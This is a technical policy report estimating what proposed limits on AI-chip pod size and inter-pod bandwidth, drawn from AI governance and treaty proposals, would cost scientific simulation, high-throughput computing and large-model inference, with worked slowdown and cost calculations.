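# What limits on interconnect and cluster size would cost scientific computing and large-model inference

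## The limits that have been proposed and what they are for

A limit on interconnect and cluster size restricts how many AI chips may work together at full speed and how fast data may pass between one such group and everything outside it. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several such limits, mostly as part of an international agreement to halt or cap the training of the most capable AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running huge amounts of data through it. For the largest models this keeps tens of thousands of chips busy for months, and the chips must constantly exchange results. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs far fewer chips per copy of the model and sends out little except text. Restricting chips to small groups with slow links between them should therefore severely hamper training and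 leave inference mostly unaffected.

Climate scientists, physicists and nuclear weapons laboratories also use this hardware, running simulations on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Companies now use it to serve large models, spreading a single model over many chips. How much a limit would hinder these users depends on its exact numbers, and the link speeds permitted by the proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

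### How chips become a cluster

Most AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs), and most of those come from Nvidia. The smallest unit of a cluster is the node, a server chassis that usually holds four to eight GPUs. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. Within a node of H100s, a connection called NVLink gives each chip about 450 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction. Chips that share the fastest links form a scale-up domain and can work almost as one device. For a long time a scale-up domain was limited to one chassis, but in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 it spans a rack of 72 GPUs, each with about 900 GB/s in each direction.

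Outside the scale-up domain, a scale-out network of switches and cables joins nodes or racks into a cluster. Each chip typically has one port of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on this network. At eight bits to the byte, the port carries 50 GB/s, a ninth of the bandwidth an H100 has inside its node.

Two numbers describe any of these links. Bandwidth is the amount of data that passes per second once a transfer is under way. Latency is the delay before the first byte arrives, however short the message. Roughly:

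time for a message ≈ latency + message size ÷ bandwidth

Latency is a few microseconds inside a cluster but milliseconds between cities, because light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre of glass fibre, a delay that better switches cannot reduce. Latency mainly slows programs that send many small messages, while limited bandwidth mainly slows those that send a few large ones. The proposed limits act on bandwidth. A transfer of 100 megabytes takes 2 milliseconds through a 400 Gb/s port. It takes 0.8 seconds at 1 Gb/s, the looser of the two caps below, and more than 13 minutes at 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), the tighter one.

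The law has already used link speed as a criterion once, in the US export controls of 2022, which covered chips with an interconnect speed of 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with slower versions for the Chinese market. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the A800 at 400 GB/s and the H800 at 300 GB/s. In 2023 the US government added both to the controlled list. The 2022 rule applied to the speed of each chip and didn't limit how many chips a buyer could join. Its threshold was also thousands of times higher than any proposed for pods. But Nvidia's response shows that a vendor will design right up to a published limit.

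### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a party would need to do what an agreement prohibits, after deciding to leave or break it. In nuclear arms control, the term usually means the time a state needs to make enough fissile material for one bomb. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), "breakout" means an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants such development to stop.

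A state with 32,000 chips in one fast cluster has hardly any breakout time beyond the training itself, because it can start the run the same day. If the same chips sit in 440 separate racks with slow links, the state could still try to train over those links. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that builds verification technology, estimates that its restrictions would stretch a three-month training run on these racks at least 350-fold, to nearly ninety years. An AI research tool generated the appendix behind this estimate, and nobody has tested it on hardware. The state could instead expel the inspectors and rewire the racks. It would then need thousands of switches, cables and optical transceivers, and would have to install them and get the cluster to run reliably while the other parties watch and decide what to do.

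Pods delay breakout because the violator has to rewire them first. The length of that delay is the most important number for breakout, but Lucid Computing's brief omits it because the brief models only the covert route. Rewiring would take much less time for a state that had quietly stockpiled network equipment. The other parties' reaction time also matters. Scher and colleagues want chips in declared facilities partly because other parties can watch and disable them more easily there, which shortens the response to a violation.

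Most of the arguments for pods rest on verification, however, and the effect on breakout is closer to a by-product. If chips physically can't train a large model together at a useful speed, an inspector can know they aren't doing it without reading anyone's code. A limit can serve one of these purposes without the other, as the speed switch discussed below shows.

### From the fixed set to the adjustable cap

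The idea of limiting a pod's external bandwidth began as a proposal for export control. Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published it in a January 2024 working paper on hardware features that might exempt some chips from US restrictions; Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces the abstract. Their "fixed set" is a group of chips, chosen in advance, with little bandwidth to the outside. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) quotes the aim as preventing "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer" and lists how to build such a restriction as an open problem.

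*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to limit connections between chips. In the fixed set, the manufacturer or installer authorises each chip to connect only with the other chips in its pod. A hardware root of trust, a small protected component used to verify the rest of the system, checks those connections, and the chips stop working if they detect new firmware or an extra chip in the pod. The adjustable cap has no permanent pod. Each chip has a secure cryptographic identity and verifies any other chip's identity before exchanging data with it. A regulator sets how many other chips each chip may connect to and can raise or lower that number later. If the regulator lowers it, the chips cut off the surplus connections themselves.

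The two versions affect other users of the hardware differently. Under an adjustable cap, a weather service could apply for a higher limit and get it without recabling, whereas under a fixed set it would need different machines. A fixed set also complicates repairs, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and a pod that rejects chips from outside the set also rejects replacements. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether the set's membership can be updated securely.

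Where to put the control is also unsettled. Cluster management software already monitors the whole machine, but an operator who wants to cheat can easily tamper with it. Switches and network cards are harder to tamper with, but they detect only the devices directly attached to them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip, so that whoever hands out the keys decides how many chips can exchange data. They credit the discussion of encrypted links to Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its connection to the host processor, and its NVLink ports would probably need the same.

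Cheaters could get around either version in several ways. They might not need to compromise every chip, because a few compromised chips could carry averaged training updates between pods. They could also route data through the host processor, at some loss of speed. O'Gara and colleagues consider deliberately adding latency to that path, but they don't discuss how this would slow simulations that use it legitimately. The larger threat is progress in decentralised training, which needs less bandwidth each year. If this continues, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would increase the burden on everyone else.

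O'Gara and colleagues do not specify a pod size or bandwidth. They leave both as research questions, so a cost estimate must use numbers from other sources.

### Pods of 128 chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example in which 128 chips have fast links to each other but very little bandwidth to the outside. That bandwidth is enough for the inputs and outputs of inference but too little for the updates that training needs. Scher and Thiergart think this limit is likely feasible with minor modifications to existing technology, provided that inspectors have physical access. By contrast, they say most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research first.

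The adversary they have in mind is a well-funded state, which widens the scope of the limit. They warn that monitoring may have to reach even fairly small data centres, because distributed training could combine sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. A university computing centre might therefore be large enough to need monitoring.

A retrofit of this kind could in principle include a switch between a slow and a fast setting, with some way for inspectors to check its position. Pods would run slow by default and fast for approved work, which would suit a laboratory that needs the full machine for two weeks. The switch looks fine for verification, but it would do almost nothing to lengthen breakout time if the owner could flip it in a minute. It would help with breakout time only if changing to the fast setting required a slow, visible step, such as installing parts that the inspectors keep. Anyone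 who proposes the switch as an easy way to spare scientific users should say whether the limit is meant for verification or for lengthening breakout time.

### Lucid Computing's racks

Lucid Computing proposes that each pod be the smallest arrangement that serves the model a facility has permission to serve with reasonable efficiency. For a model with an estimated 6 trillion parameters (weights), that means one GB200 rack, with 72 GPUs and 13.5 terabytes of fast memory attached to them. A device at the edge of the pod, called a traffic shaper, throttles the data going in and out.

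The appendix derives the limit of 1 Gb/s each way from the most traffic a fully loaded rack could legitimately produce. The heaviest case it considers is a stream of image-filled requests, which brings in 30 to 60 megabytes per second. The cap is equivalent to 125 megabytes per second, at least double that. The shaper averages traffic over 60 seconds. If it does allow bursts within the minute, a user could send 7.5 gigabytes quickly and then wait, which would suit some simulation codes much better than a steady low rate.

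Two further elements of the design don't concern bandwidth. The first is a router that assigns each incoming request to a pod at random, so that a cheater can't pass intermediate results from one particular pod to the next. Lucid Computing says this may slow legitimate inference under heavy load and wants more research on it. The second is a requirement that each pod only take in requests and return answers, with any web search or code execution happening elsewhere. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers. It would rule out scientific computing such as climate modelling, which doesn't consist of requests and answers and so could not run on such a pod, however fast the link. It therefore makes sense to estimate the design's effect on science only for its pod size and bandwidth cap.

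The design also has security gaps. It targets new models much larger than those now in service and does little to hinder training a model that fits inside one rack. According to the appendix, the training penalty could be as low as 25-fold if an operator could choose which pods share a router, which is why the design calls for auditors to shuffle the assignment periodically. These gaps matter to other users because the obvious fixes are smaller pods and slower links.

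### The registration threshold

The MIRI draft agreement defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their chassis total more than 25 Gb/s, or if their owner has networked them to work on something together. The 25 Gb/s threshold is used only to decide whether separate boxes count as one cluster, and a declared cluster may have links of any speed.

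Each government would have 120 days to bring all such clusters into declared facilities open to inspection, while smaller clusters could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few private individuals own that many H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and partly because 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the amount of training computation the draft prohibits. Any machine of scientific interest is far above the threshold, and the draft includes supercomputers in its list of examples, but non-AI work could continue in a declared facility. The burdens would come from inspections, notice of chip transfers, a provision that discourages housing AI chips with unrelated computers, and perhaps moving smaller clusters into larger data centres. Scher and colleagues present their thresholds as best guesses and say this one might have to drop to 8.

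### The three limits to be costed

The rest of this report uses three limits as reference cases. The 128-chip pod limit combines Scher and Thiergart's pod with an outside link of 1 Mb/s, a deliberately strict reading of "very low".

| | Pod size | Inter-pod bandwidth, each way | Chips covered | Ban or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **128-chip pod limit** (pod from Scher and Thiergart) | 128 H100s, i.e. 16 nodes of eight | 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) | AI chips in data centres that could contribute to a large training run, possibly quite small ones | Ban on larger fast clusters, with inspection |
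| **Rack pod limit** (Lucid Computing) | One rack of 72 GPUs | 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | GPUs in declared facilities | Ban on larger fast clusters, with inspection |
| **Registration threshold** (MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues) | No maximum; applies above 16 H100-equivalents | No maximum | All AI chips in clusters above the threshold | Declaration and monitoring; the draft bans large training runs separately |

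The two pods are closer in size than their chip counts suggest, but their limits on external bandwidth are very different. GB200 chips are faster than H100s, so a rack of 72 is equivalent to roughly 180 H100s, and it has about a third more fast memory than 128 H100s. With ordinary 400 Gb/s ports, the 72 chips would have 3.6 terabytes per second of external bandwidth. The rack pod limit cuts this by a factor of about 29,000, while the 128-chip pod limit cuts that pod's bandwidth by a factor of about 51 million, to 1 Mb/s. At four bytes per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), 1 Mb/s carries some 31,000 tokens per second in each direction, and Lucid Computing's appendix allows for a busy rack taking in up to 450,000. On those figures, the tighter limit would constrain even plain text inference.

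### What exists so far

No government has put any of the three into force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. Lucid Computing says its design has been neither implemented nor red-teamed (deliberately attacked to find its faults), and plans a first prototype on a partner's cluster. The chip-level versions seem further off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that, according to surveys of the field, enforcement mechanisms in particular are largely policy proposals without a buildable chip design. A limit adopted in a hurry is more likely to use a throttled cable with an inspector beside it, because that needs no new chip.

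Limits enforced through networking equipment are also the most likely to harm activities other than AI training. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to avoid this when those activities use the same equipment. A throttled switch slows all the data passing through it, whether it comes from a training run or an ocean simulation. Moving the control into the AI chip would spare machines built only from ordinary processors, but many scientific supercomputers now get most of their speed from the same GPUs that train language models, so the problem remains for them in either case.

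## How to estimate the loss from a limit

What a limit costs a user depends mainly on how much data the user's program must move between pods and how long it computes between transfers. Most simulations repeat the same step many thousands of times, as does AI training, so an estimate needs only the time for one step with and without the limit. The procedure is:

1. Count the bytes and messages that each pod must exchange with other pods per step.
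2. Convert them into seconds: communication time = messages × latency + bytes ÷ bandwidth.
3. Combine this with the computing time, once as if the two never overlap and once as if they overlap completely.
4. Estimate how long the same job would take inside a single pod, if it fits there.
5. Take the smaller loss and convert it into money.

The procedure is for the two pod limits, since the registration threshold doesn't slow any program down.

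### What crosses the pod boundary

Only traffic between pods counts toward the loss, because links inside a pod keep their speed. The distinction between the two kinds of link matters even on ordinary networks. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, which treats all links alike, on one all-reduce across 64 GPUs. The model underestimated the run time by 15% and overstated the sensitivity to latency almost fourfold.

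A simulation of air, water or metal usually divides space into cells and gives each pod one block of them. Updating a cell requires the values in the adjacent cells, so each pod must receive the outermost layer of its neighbours' blocks, a transfer called the halo exchange. If a block is a cube with n cells along each edge, the pod computes n³ cells but sends only the roughly 6n² on the surface, so the ratio of traffic to work is about 6/n. With 2,000 cells per edge, the block has 8 billion cells, of which about 24 million, or 0.3%, are on the surface. If each cell stores ten 8-byte variables, the pod holds 640 GB and sends about 1.9 GB per step.

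*LogP* (Culler, Karp and colleagues, 1996) concluded from this ratio that communication time becomes trivial once the problem is large enough, which is often true on an ordinary network. Under the rack pod limit, however, sending 1.9 GB takes 15 seconds, and memory limits how large a block can grow. A rack of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips has 20.7 TB of fast memory, according to the cloud company Lambda, enough for a cube of about 6,400 cells per edge. Exchanging its halo would take more than two and a half minutes per step at 1 Gb/s, while the chips can read their whole memory in 13 milliseconds.

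Some methods need data from the whole grid. A Fourier transform, which splits a field into waves of different lengths, works along complete lines of the grid, one direction at a time. No pod can hold complete lines in every direction, so the program has to rearrange the entire grid between passes. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, noted that sweeping a mesh along different axes means transposing all its points in storage. With K pods, each pod keeps 1/K of its data and sends the rest, which is half with 2 pods and 99% with 100. For the 640 GB block above, each rearrangement sends 634 GB, some 330 times the halo, and takes 1.4 hours at 1 Gb/s. Larger blocks don't reduce the fraction sent. A better data layout can reduce the number of rearrangements, as Culler and colleagues point out for the Fourier transform, but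 some remain.

The traffic an all-reduce sends between pods depends on the size of the result, because each pod can first combine its own chips' values and send out one copy. A simulation that checks its total energy sends 8 bytes, while training sends one value per parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, Scher and Thiergart calculate 812 GB in each direction for every 6.2-second step.

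File traffic also counts if the storage is outside the pod. On the US supercomputer Stampede, files and messages between nodes travelled over the same network, according to *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018). A 10 TB checkpoint (a saved copy of the program's state for restarting after a failure) takes 22 hours to transfer at 1 Gb/s and two and a half years at 1 Mb/s, so either limit more or less requires storage inside each pod. Loading model weights is also slow. Llama's would take about 75 days over Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s link, so they suggest equipment that occasionally opens a fast connection, for instance once every 48 hours.

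### From bytes to seconds

The formula in step 2 is the latency-bandwidth model. Computer scientists have refined it mainly by separating delays that it lumps together. LogP, the model of Culler and colleagues, has four parameters: the latency L; the overhead o, which is the time a processor itself spends sending or receiving a message; the gap g, the shortest interval between two messages; and the number of processors P. A short message takes L + 2o. A later version, LogGP, adds a gap per byte, G, which is the inverse of bandwidth. A message of m bytes then takes

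time = L + 2o + (m − 1) × G

For a limit that only reduces bandwidth, the simple formula is usually good enough. Overhead matters if enforcement makes the chips do extra work for each message, such as encrypting it in software. *Effects of Communication Latency, Overhead, and Bandwidth in a Cluster Architecture* (Martin, Vahdat and colleagues, 1997) varied the parameters separately on a real cluster of 32 processors. Raising the overhead from 3 to 103 microseconds slowed programs by a factor of 60. Extra latency and lower bandwidth per byte slowed them surprisingly little, because a processor can compute while a message is in transit but not while it is handling one. The bandwidth result is unlikely to hold for the rack pod limit's 29,000-fold cut.

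Latency and bandwidth contribute equally to a message's transfer time when its size equals latency times bandwidth. On a normal cluster, with a latency of 5 microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 GB/s, this size is 250 KB, and latency dominates for smaller messages. At 1 Gb/s and the same latency, it is 625 bytes, so bandwidth dominates for almost all messages. But if the throttling device added a millisecond to each message, the size would rise to about 125 KB. A solver that computes 1,000 global sums per step, each of which has to wait for the previous one, would then lose at least a second per step, although the sums total only 8 KB. A proposal for a bandwidth limit should therefore also state how much latency the device may add.

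### Combining transfers with computing

If computing and communication don't overlap, a step takes the sum of their times. If they overlap fully, it takes the longer of the two times. Real programs fall between these estimates, which differ by at most a factor of two.

For programs where this range is too wide, *LLAMP* (Shen, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact method. It records a program's computations and messages, then finds the longest chain in which each item has to wait for the one before it. In the paper's smallest example, one processor sends a message to another. The chain that includes the message takes L + 1.115 microseconds, where L is the latency, and the longest chain without it takes 1.5 microseconds. Latency therefore doesn't lengthen the run until it exceeds 0.385 microseconds, after which each extra microsecond of latency adds a microsecond to the run.

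Suppose each pod computes for 1 second per step and must exchange 1 GB with other pods. The baseline is one 400 Gb/s port, though a pod with many ports would be faster.

| | Time for 1 GB | Step without overlap | Step with full overlap | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary port, 50 GB/s | 0.02 s | 1.02 s | 1 s | 1 |
| Rack pod limit, 125 MB/s | 8 s | 9 s | 8 s | 8 to 9 |
| 128-chip pod limit, 125 KB/s | 8,000 s | 8,001 s | 8,000 s | 7,800 to 8,000 |

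Overlap hardly matters here, because there is so little computing to hide the transfer behind.

Amdahl's law explains why a small amount of communication can do so much damage. If a fraction s of a program can't run in parallel, N processors speed it up by a factor of

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

However many processors the user adds, the speedup never exceeds 1/s, as Gustafson, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, restates it. With s at 1%, a thousand processors give a speedup of 91 and an infinite number gives 100. The same reasoning applies when one part of a program gets slower. If a program spends a fraction f of its time on traffic between pods, and a limit makes that traffic r times slower, then without overlap

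slowdown = 1 − f + f × r

With r at 29,000, a program that spends 0.1% of its time on this traffic slows down 30-fold. The slowdown stays below a factor of two only if that share is under 0.0035%.

### Running inside one pod

The user can also avoid the slow link by running the job on a single pod. A job that used K pods then takes roughly K times as long. In the example above, under the rack pod limit, a single pod is faster for jobs that used up to about eight pods, and spreading out is faster for larger ones. Under the 128-chip pod limit, a single pod is faster for jobs that used up to about 7,800 pods, or a million H100s. For practically any job that fits in one pod, the loss under that limit is therefore a factor of K and doesn't depend on the link's exact bandwidth.

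Using a few pods is rarely a good compromise for a halo-exchange code. Splitting the domain among fewer pods gives each one a larger block with a larger surface, so each pod has more to compute and more data to send.

Whether a job fits in one pod usually depends on why its owner wanted so many chips. Strong scaling uses extra chips to finish a fixed-size problem sooner, while weak scaling increases the size of the problem along with the number of chips. Gustafson, Montry and Benner measured both on the same machine in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*. Its 1,024 processors were 502 to 637 times as fast as one processor on problems of fixed size, and 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast when the problem grew in proportion to the number of processors. Weak scaling looks much better on an ordinary network, but it leaves the user worse off under a pod limit, because a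 problem that has grown to fill the memory of many pods won't fit in one.

A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 TB of fast memory, and a GB200 rack has 13.5 TB. Nvidia advertises 30 TB of unified memory for the rack, but this includes slower memory attached to the ordinary processors. A simulation with 100 of the 640 GB blocks described earlier needs 64 TB, more than any of these. Its owner can accept the slow links, keep most of the data on storage inside the pod and swap it in piece by piece, or use a coarser grid. Doubling the spacing between cells in all three directions cuts the memory to 8 TB, which fits in either the pod or the rack. The simulation is then less detailed, and a slowdown factor doesn't include that loss.

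### From slowdown to money

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RailX*, cite an average price of $3 million for a GB200 rack, or about $42,000 per chip. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is $1.19 per chip-hour. If a rack draws 120 kW and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds 13 cents. The total of $1.32 is a minimum because it leaves out buildings, staff and the owner's profit.

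Without the limit, a job that runs on ten racks for 100 hours uses 72,000 chip-hours and costs about $95,000. Under the rack pod limit, with the transfer times from the table, the same job spread over ten racks without overlap takes 882 hours and costs about $840,000. This cost is somewhat too high because waiting chips draw less power than busy ones. On a single rack, the job takes about 980 hours but uses no more chip-hours than it did without the limit. Using ten racks instead of one saves about four days but costs almost nine times as much.

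Time to result and total throughput therefore need separate estimates. A computing centre with a long queue can give each rack a different job and complete about as much work per month as it did without the limit, and it may even complete more. In measurements by Gustafson and colleagues, 1,024 processors working on a fixed problem did the work of only 500 to 640, and independent jobs would have avoided much of that waste. But each user now waits 41 days instead of four. If the delay is only an inconvenience, the loss is the value of the result per day times the extra days. If the result is a weather forecast that arrives after the weather it predicts, the loss is the forecast's entire value.

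Work that users give up on is the easiest loss to miss. It uses no chip-hours, so an analyst who counts only computing costs would record it as a saving. The work was worth at least what users paid for it before the limit.

A limit can also save money on networking, which has to be subtracted from the loss. Feng and colleagues estimate that the scale-out network adds about 22% to the price of a rack, roughly $660,000. A new machine built as separate pods would avoid much of that cost, but the owner of an existing machine has already paid it.

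### How accurate such estimates are

Shen and colleagues tested their predictions on a 188-node cluster by delaying real messages. A helper program on the receiving node held each message for a set time before passing it on. Across seven scientific applications, the predicted run times were generally within 2% of the measured ones. Bonato and colleagues extended the method to AI workloads. Their predictions for training runs on up to 4,096 GPUs had a mean error of about 9% against real hardware.

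Both tests are encouraging, but neither was run at bandwidths near the proposed limits. Bonato and colleagues checked their model only at the network's normal bandwidth, then used it to predict the effect of slower links, down to 10 Gb/s. The rack pod limit leaves each of the 72 chips 14 Mb/s, about 700 times less. But the calculation is simpler at such low speeds. Nearly all the time is spent moving data, and equals the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth, so an error in the byte count causes about the same percentage error in the result, and most other errors have little effect.

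One of their predictions also shows why it's worth checking results against a simple ceiling. They report that training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 128 GPUs would take nearly 30 times as long at 20 Gb/s. They give 200 Gb/s as the normal speed for this workload, and in a model like theirs, cutting bandwidth by a factor of ten can't slow a program more than tenfold. The reported slowdown would fit a baseline of 800 Gb/s, so it probably rests on a different comparison from the one stated.

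Testing a 1 Gb/s limit directly takes little equipment. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) ran two servers as separate processes on one workstation, each with its own GPU, and used a standard Linux tool to limit the link between them to 1 Gb/s and add 0.25 milliseconds of delay each way. Traffic in both directions shared that 1 Gb/s, so the measured communication times may be up to twice as long as between two real machines. Even with an error of that size, a similar test with a climate or physics code would probably be more informative to a regulator than another modeled estimate.

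### Common mistakes

Many estimates start from advertised speeds, which can make the loss look too large. *Noise in the Clouds* (2022) tested machines that four cloud providers advertised at 100 Gb/s, but a single connection peaked at 50 Gb/s on Amazon's cloud and 30 Gb/s on Google's. Reaching 80 Gb/s took many connections at once. Assuming 100 Gb/s for a program that was getting 30 overstates the cut in bandwidth more than threefold. Using peak chip speeds also overstates the loss, because it makes the computing time look too short. If the 1 second of computing in the worked example were really 4 seconds, the slowdown under the rack pod limit would be 3 instead of 9.

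Average rates, by contrast, understate the loss. The XDMoD analysis sampled network use every ten minutes and warns that rates during bursts are likely to be considerably higher. Suppose a program sends 1 GB every 20 seconds. Its average of 50 MB/s is well below the rack pod limit of 125 MB/s, but under that limit each transfer takes 8 seconds. If the program has to wait for each transfer, the run takes 40% longer. Lucid Computing's 60-second averaging might remove this loss.

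The largest errors come from assuming that nobody will rewrite the program. Llama's training traffic of 131 GB/s is about a million times what the 128-chip pod limit allows. Scher and Thiergart think developers could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would reduce the slowdown to about 100-fold. Such changes bring little benefit on a normal network, where communication may take only 10% of the time, but reducing communication becomes the most useful thing a programmer can do when a throttled link raises that share above 99%.

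Scientific programmers would have the same incentive but fewer options. Shen and colleagues found that choosing a better all-reduce algorithm made one weather model four times as tolerant of latency. A simulation can also fetch a halo five layers deep and compute five steps before the next exchange. That cuts the number of messages to a fifth, but the program still sends at least as many bytes, so it helps with latency but not with a bandwidth cap. To send fewer bytes, the program would have to compress the boundary values or store them less precisely, and its users would have to show that the results are still correct. An estimate should give one figure for the code as it is and another for a version its developers could realistically write, with their salaries included in the cost.

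## Workloads that a limit would barely affect

A limit on the links between pods costs little if the work already consists of separate pieces. A physicist who simulates a million particle collisions can send each batch to a different machine and collect the results in any order. This is loosely coupled work, which computing centres usually call high-throughput computing. Two questions identify it:

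1. Does any piece need another piece's result before it can finish?
2. Does one piece fit in a pod's memory, about 10 TB for 128 H100s or 13.5 TB for a GB200 rack?

A workload can run with a slowdown factor close to 1 if it divides into pieces that each fit in one pod and don't communicate with each other while running, as long as each pod's link to the outside can carry the input and output. Processors working on the same piece can still communicate often, because that traffic stays inside the pod. An ocean model split across two pods doesn't meet these conditions, because the pods must swap boundary data at every step (a halo exchange). A search that uses each round of results to choose the next round of runs can meet them, because each run finishes independently and outputs only a few numbers.

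### Volunteers, grids and pools

Some scientific computing needs no faster a connection between computers than home internet. Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins, and BOINC, a platform for many similar projects, send small work units to volunteers' computers. Each computer works alone for hours or days and then returns its result. In spring 2020, after many people volunteered during the pandemic, Folding@home reported a combined speed of more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. The particle physics laboratory CERN has its own BOINC project, LHC@home, which *HEPchain* (2023) describes alongside the laboratory's main computing grid.

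None of the three reference limits would affect these projects much. A home computer with one or two GPUs is far below the registration threshold. The threshold's rule on chips that one owner has networked together wouldn't apply either, because volunteers' chips have many thousands of owners. A regulator worried about training over the internet might want to extend that rule to networked chips with different owners, and volunteer science would then need an explicit exception.

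The main grid, the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), processes data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It has about 1.4 million processor cores at over 170 sites and runs more than 2 million tasks a day, according to CERN's *The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG)*. The work splits well because a program can analyse each event, meaning one recorded or simulated collision, without looking at the others. Habib, Roser and colleagues (2016), in *ASCR/HEP Exascale Requirements Review Report*, describe a typical job as one program on one core with about 2 GB of memory. The job reads a 1 GB file of 666 simulated events, spends about 50 seconds on each, and after roughly nine hours writes a file of similar size.

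Other fields share general-purpose pools. The Open Science Pool (OSPool) combines spare capacity from over 100 US institutions. *Campus Services and the Contributor Community* (Cartwright, Koch and Rynge, 2026) reports that the pool ran nearly 390 million jobs in a year and used around 340 million core-hours, so the average job used about 52 core-minutes. Its job count rose from 185 million in 2024 to 421 million in the latest twelve months, according to *OSPool Boasts 48% Growth in Users* (Dorros, 2026). The European federation EGI (2026) reports 8 billion core-hours of high-throughput computing in 2025, equivalent to more than 900,000 cores running all year. These totals overlap because the WLCG draws on both European and American infrastructure (Lazuka, *Celebrating two decades of global scientific computing*). Lazuka also reports that part of the grid switched to protein-folding studies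 during the pandemic.

The grids count their capacity in ordinary processor cores, which a limit on AI chips wouldn't affect. Such a limit may affect them more in the future, though. Litmaath (2026), in *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC*, expects GPUs to do a growing share of event reconstruction, and says some countries may contribute supercomputer time instead of dedicated grid machines.

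### Screening, sweeps and ensembles

Virtual drug screening scores molecules by how well they might bind to a protein. Each molecule is scored independently, so any number of pods can divide the list. Suppose a library holds a billion molecules, each written as a 100-byte line of text, and a GPU needs one second per molecule. A pod of 128 GPUs would take 90 days to score the library, while even a 1 Mb/s link would deliver all 100 GB in about nine. If the GPU needed only a tenth of a second per molecule, scoring and delivery would take about equally long. With any faster method, the GPUs would sit idle part of the time because the link couldn't deliver molecules fast enough.

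Monte Carlo studies repeat a calculation with different random numbers, and parameter sweeps repeat it with different settings. Each run may take only a handful of numbers as input. The size of the output depends on what the user keeps. An average takes a few bytes, but the particle physics simulations that Habib and colleagues describe write about 1 GB per job.

Weather services run a forecast model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge. The members of such an ensemble don't exchange data, so each can run in its own pod. But each member is a tightly coupled simulation that must run fast enough inside one pod to be useful. This is easy for AI weather models and much harder for conventional ones.

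Sequence analysis, which compares stretches of DNA or protein with known ones, is just as easy to split up. The hard part is the amount of data it has to read.

### How much of a centre's work fits in one pod

Plenty of tightly coupled work also fits in a single pod. Job records from large computing centres indicate roughly how much, but the share depends on whether one counts jobs or machine time.

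Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the US Department of Energy centre NERSC, has four Nvidia A100s in each GPU node. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,703 jobs from March 2025 and found that 85% used a single node. Of the four-GPU jobs, 12% left three of their GPUs unused throughout.

Machine time is distributed very differently from job counts. The table compares job counts from *Analyzing Resource Utilization in an HPC System* (Li, Michelogiannakis and colleagues, 2023) with node-hours (nodes multiplied by hours) from *NERSC-10 Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2020). The job counts leave out jobs shorter than an hour.

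| Nodes per job | Share of jobs, Perlmutter GPU nodes, November 2022 (Li and colleagues) | Share of node-hours, NERSC machines, 2018 (Austin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 88% | 14% |
| 4 to 16 | 8% | 10% |
| 16 to 64 | 3% | 20% |
| More than 64 | 2% | 57% |

Rounding takes both columns to 101%, and the two studies put a job of exactly 4, 16 or 64 nodes in different rows.

A 64-node job fits in either pod. In the 2022 study, 64 GPU nodes had 10.2 TB of fast memory, the same as 128 H100s, and 64 nodes of the 2018 machines had at most about 8 TB. About 98% of the jobs would therefore fit, but they may account for only 44% of the machine time. Some larger jobs would also fit, because only about a quarter of the 2018 workload used more than half of the memory on its nodes. If every job below 256 nodes fit, the share of machine time would reach 60%.

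The 2018 machines had no GPUs, but an early sample from Perlmutter shows a similar pattern. *A Holistic View of Memory Utilization on Perlmutter*, by Li, Michelogiannakis and colleagues, covers two weeks in June 2022. On the GPU nodes, jobs of fewer than 4 nodes made up 27% of the total, and jobs of up to 64 nodes made up about 49%. The paper describes these percentages once as shares of nodes and once as shares of jobs. They seem more likely to be shares of nodes, because two-thirds of the GPU jobs counted that November used only one node.

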